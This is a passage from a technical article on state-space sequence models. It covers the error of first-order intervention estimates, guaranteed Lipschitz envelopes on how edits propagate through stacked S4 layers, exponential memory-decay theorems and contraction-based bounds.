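The slope φ'(a_r) varies with the recorded run, so the coefficient depends on s and t separately, not only on the lag t − s. Automatic differentiation software can do all of step 2 in one forward pass, as a Jacobian–vector product. Writing it out with kernels instead shows which layers and lags contribute to the result.

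A simple improvement is to use the exact difference φ(a_t + d_t) − φ(a_t) at the first activation instead of the slope of φ, because d_t is known exactly there. This change alone makes the prediction exact in the squaring example, and in a deeper network it removes the first activation's approximation error. Doing the same at every later nonlinearity amounts to rerunning the network.

The error can last much longer than the nonlinear part of the response. In the squaring example, suppose a constant input holds the first layer's output at 1, and an edit adds 1 at one step. At lag k, the square changes by 2 × 0.5^k + 0.25^k, and the first-order prediction omits the second term. Immediately after squaring, the omitted share of the change falls from 33 percent at lag 0 to 1.5 percent at lag 5. But the second layer's slow mode retains the early error, so the omitted share at that layer's output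 never falls below about 23 percent.

Shrinking the edit is a way to check the calculation. With smooth activations, halving a small edit should roughly quarter the error of the first-order prediction, which roughly halves the error as a share of the effect. With ReLUs, the error should be zero once the edit is too small to push any value across its threshold. If a fixed percentage error remains as the edit shrinks, the analyst has probably used the wrong kernel, missed a path such as the residual connection, or predicted a different edit from the one in the rerun. Very small edits need double precision.

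In transformers, first-order predictions can be far from measured effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two for connections within a network and found a weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were roughly twice the measured effects. For one outlying connection, the researchers moved the activation gradually towards its new value. The effect levelled off before the activation reached that value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

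In fourteen combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found average errors between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects for the five components with the largest effects. Most of the error came from the response of the later network, not from the activation function at the edited component. Correcting with only that function's second derivative produced errors above 750 percent. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

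Even a correction based on the whole network's curvature can fail for a large edit. On a task where Pythia-410M must choose which of two names completes a sentence, one such correction raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. Dividing the edit into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18 percent.

For the five of the fourteen combinations that involved recalling facts, the five-step correction still left errors of 32 to 64 percent. On the three smaller models, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from the old value to the new one, gave errors within about half a percentage point of those from the five-step correction. With enough steps, both methods must converge on the true effect of the edit. Their close agreement suggests that both had nearly converged, so the remaining error may have come from a mismatch between the edit in the estimate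 and the edit in the rerun, rather than from curvature. Repeating the test with more steps and smaller edits would help settle this.

To decide which estimates to check, Zhang and Wang also propose dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 for this ratio flagged 40 percent of components and caught 89 percent of all components with errors above 50 percent, although only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. The method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reruns the model for a few edits and learns from the errors how to adjust the other estimates. The paper notes that accurate estimates for separate edits don't guarantee an accurate prediction when the edits are made together.

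These error rates come from transformers, whose attention weights also change with the input. In a stack of S4 layers, the paths between steps are fixed, and only the activations and normalizations cause errors in a first-order approximation. This removes one source of error, but the total could still be large, so the rerun is necessary.

### A guaranteed envelope

An upper limit on the effect needs no recorded run if the activations have bounded slopes and the network has no normalization. Let ℓ be the largest absolute slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and about 1.129 for GELU. A change of d_t before the activation then causes a change of at most ℓ|d_t| after it, however large d_t is. The first layer's output changes by |K^(1)_k δ| at lag k, so the second layer's output changes by at most

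ℓ |δ| Σ_j |K^(2)_{k−j}| |K^(1)_j|, with j running from 0 to k

In this sum, lag 0 of each kernel includes D. The bound convolves the absolute kernels and holds for every input sequence and every edit size. For a whole S4 block with mixing matrix W and a residual connection, the bound on each channel's change follows from the bounds for the previous block:

E^(n)_k = E^(n−1)_k + ℓ |W| Σ_j |K^(n)_{k−j}| E^(n−1)_j

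Here E_k is a vector with one entry per channel, K^(n) multiplies each channel by its own kernel, and the bars denote elementwise absolute values. The recursion starts with |δ| in the edited channel at lag 0.

With a ReLU between the kernels 0.5^k and 0.9^k, a unit edit changes the output at lag 2 by at most 0.81 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 1.51. The change reaches this bound if the ReLU's input stays positive throughout. GELU raises the bound to about 1.70. Squaring and gated linear units have no maximum slope, so the change can be bounded only if the signal's size has a known limit.

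Depth can make the envelope last much longer than any single layer's decay time. For example, in a stack of twelve layers without residual connections, each with the kernel 0.01 × 0.99^k and a ReLU, every layer has a decay time of 99.5 steps, but the stack's envelope peaks at lag 1,088. If the input to every ReLU stays positive, the actual effect follows this curve.

In other networks the envelope is very loose, because absolute values ignore cancellation between modes, channels and paths. If the twelve kernels were 0.99^k without the factor of 0.01, the limits over all lags would add up to 10^24. Normalization loosens the envelope further, because it can amplify by up to 316 per layer, which compounds to a factor of 10^30 over twelve layers before counting the learned scales. A limit that uses the smallest spread seen in recorded data is more realistic, but it no longer covers every possible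 input.

Bounding how much several layers together can amplify a change can give a tighter result than multiplying their separate bounds. Suppose the first layer multiplies channel 1 by 10 and channel 2 by 0.1, a ReLU follows, and the second layer multiplies channel 1 by 0.1 and channel 2 by 10. Each layer can amplify a change tenfold, so multiplying the two bounds gives 100, although no change can end up larger than it began. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overestimate by passing a matrix from each layer to the next to record how sensitive each direction already is. In the example, its condition gives the correct bound of 1.

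Their limit applies to the energy of the output change over the whole sequence, so it doesn't identify the lag at which the effect occurs. It also requires activation slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes GELU. Yoshino and colleagues designed LipSSM so that its weights always satisfy the condition, but an analyst could also test whether an existing network satisfies it. Once the weights are fixed, the condition is linear in the unknown matrices, so a semidefinite programming solver can search for those matrices.

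### Any map, but exponentially decaying memory

The envelope also helps explain two results that can seem contradictory. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (Wang and Xue, 2023) proves that stacks of linear recurrences with activations between them can approximate any bounded, continuous, causal and time-invariant map on sequences of a given length. It also proves that the memory of any such stack decays exponentially.

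The first construction uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which writes a continuous function of many variables using only sums and functions of one variable. Two layers approximate the inner one-variable function at each step, a third forms weighted sums over time, and two more approximate the outer function. The number of hidden units grows in proportion to the sequence length. The second construction approximates the Volterra series by writing each higher-order kernel as a sum of products of ordinary kernels, and its size does not depend explicitly on sequence length. Neither construction gives an estimate of how many units a given accuracy requires or shows that training would find the right weights.

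Wang and Xue define memory in a nonlinear network using an input that is 0 before time 0 and 1 afterwards. The memory function at time t is the absolute value of the output's rate of change. In a linear layer this equals the absolute value of the kernel at t, because the response to a constant input is the running sum of the kernel, so its rate of change at t is the kernel's value there.

In discrete steps, the memory function is |y_t − y_{t−1}|. For a network that starts at rest, time invariance means that y_{t−1} is also the output at step t when the input switches on one step later. The two inputs differ only at step 0, so the memory function is the size of the effect at step t of an intervention that changes u_0 from 0 to 1 while every later input is 1.

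By the theorem, if the recurrences are stable and the activations are Lipschitz continuous (their slopes are bounded), then the memory function shrinks faster than e^{−c_0 t} for some positive constant c_0. In discrete time, this follows from the envelope, because convolving several exponentially decaying kernels gives another exponentially decaying sequence, and bounded slopes only multiply it by a constant. Any positive c_0 below the decay rate of the slowest mode in the stack works.

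Two details of the published argument need correcting. The paper allows eigenvalues "bounded by 1", but a recurrence with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 can have a kernel that never decays, so the bound must be strict. An intermediate proposition also states that if a layer's input settles at rate c_0, its output settles at the same rate. This fails for a constant input, which satisfies the assumption for every c_0, because the output still approaches its limit only as fast as the layer's own modes allow. The theorem still holds because it requires only that the output settle at some positive rate, which can be smaller than the input's.

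The universality result applies to sequences of a fixed length, so it doesn't conflict with the decay result, which describes the response in the long run. A network can reproduce a 1,000-step delay on 4,000-step sequences and still have a response that decays exponentially beyond 4,000 steps. Covering longer sequences or reducing the error may require a different network with more units or slower modes.

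A single step input can also miss memory that other inputs would reveal. If the first layer has the kernel −0.99^k and a ReLU follows, the step makes the ReLU's input negative, so the memory function is zero. The effect of a negative input would pass through the ReLU and decay slowly. Measuring the effects of edits on real sequences avoids this problem, but the results apply only to those sequences.

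Wang and Xue tested the theorem on recurrent networks with random weights, with 100 repetitions for each type of network. For a plain state-space model with tanh between layers, the memory function stayed below a falling straight line on a logarithmic scale, as exponential decay requires. Randomly initialized S4 models showed the same pattern with a slower decline, as expected from an initialization designed for long memory. The plots illustrate the theorem but add little evidence about real models, because none of the networks had been trained. Training could change both the rate of decay and the constant that multiplies the exponential.

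They argue that the results also apply to S4, despite its normalization and residual connections. This is reasonable for the decay, because layer normalization with a positive ε still has a bounded slope and a residual connection adds no recurrence. However, the constant in the bound may be extremely large, so the theorem guarantees that the decay eventually happens, but not that it will be visible within the sequence.

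### Contraction bounds

Later work assumes contraction instead of separate linear layers. A recurrence is contractive if each step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states that receive the same inputs by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1. This assumption covers recurrences that are nonlinear in the state, which Wang and Xue's theorem does not.

Song derives an explicit limit for the new state F(S, Z) computed from the old state S and the input Z. Suppose that an input changes the state at a rate of at most K, the state changes the output at a rate of at most M, and the old state changes the new one at a rate of at most ρ. An input from k steps ago then passes once into the state, k times through the recurrence and once into the output. By the chain rule, the output's derivative with respect to it is at most

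M K ρ^k, for k ≥ 1

The limits hold everywhere in the permitted range of states and inputs, so we can integrate the derivative over an edit of size δ to show that its effect is at most M K ρ^k |δ|.

A stack of stable layers does not automatically meet Song's condition in its stored coordinates. For example, suppose two layers each have a one-number state and an eigenvalue of 0.9, with a ReLU between them. When the ReLU is active, the matrix that updates the pair of states is [0.9, 0; 0.9, 0.9], which can stretch a difference between states by a factor of 1.46 in one step. Dividing the second state by 18 changes the lower-left entry to 0.05 and reduces the factor to at most 0.95. The output must then multiply that state by 18, which raises M. The stack is therefore contractive, but with a larger constant that allows for the initial growth depth can cause.

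*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) uses a continuous-time condition and lists S4 as a special case when A_c + A_cᵀ is at most −2I, meaning that all eigenvalues of the sum are −2 or lower. S4's initial HiPPO matrix does not satisfy this, because its normal part contributes exactly −I to the sum and its rank-one part makes the sum more negative in only one direction. For N = 2, the eigenvalues of the sum are −1 and −5. Doubling A_c, which is equivalent to doubling the step size, meets the condition. Without doubling, the initial states still converge, at a guaranteed rate of e^{−t/2}.

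Song's bound also implies that if the ideal forecast gives an input from j steps back the slowly decaying weight 1/j^1.5, reducing the excess forecast error a hundredfold requires the contraction margin −ln ρ to be roughly ten times smaller, apart from a logarithmic factor. The model must therefore allow decay times about ten times longer. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the model's weights must also produce the right response at each lag.

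Song tested this with trained models whose contraction factor could not exceed a set limit. The widest diagonal state-space model left 0.0007 percent of the variance unexplained when the target decayed exponentially at that limit, 1.1 percent for a power-law target, and 4.5 percent for an exponential target that decayed more slowly than the limit allowed. The slower exponential was harder to fit than the power law, so the difficulty came from the mismatch in decay rather than the power law's shape. As the limit approached 1, the diagonal model kept improving on the power-law target, while a nonlinear gated model stopped improving. These tests used contexts of 64 steps and independent random inputs, so they provide little evidence about very long sequences.

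Independent inputs matter because correlated inputs can carry old information, so a contractive model may respond to something that happened 1,000 steps ago if recent inputs still reflect it. Contraction only bounds the effect of changing the old input while the later ones stay fixed. Song also notes that selective models, whose decay depends on the input, can be far from contractive on some inputs while remaining stable overall. A bound for such a model would have to use the decay along each input sequence.
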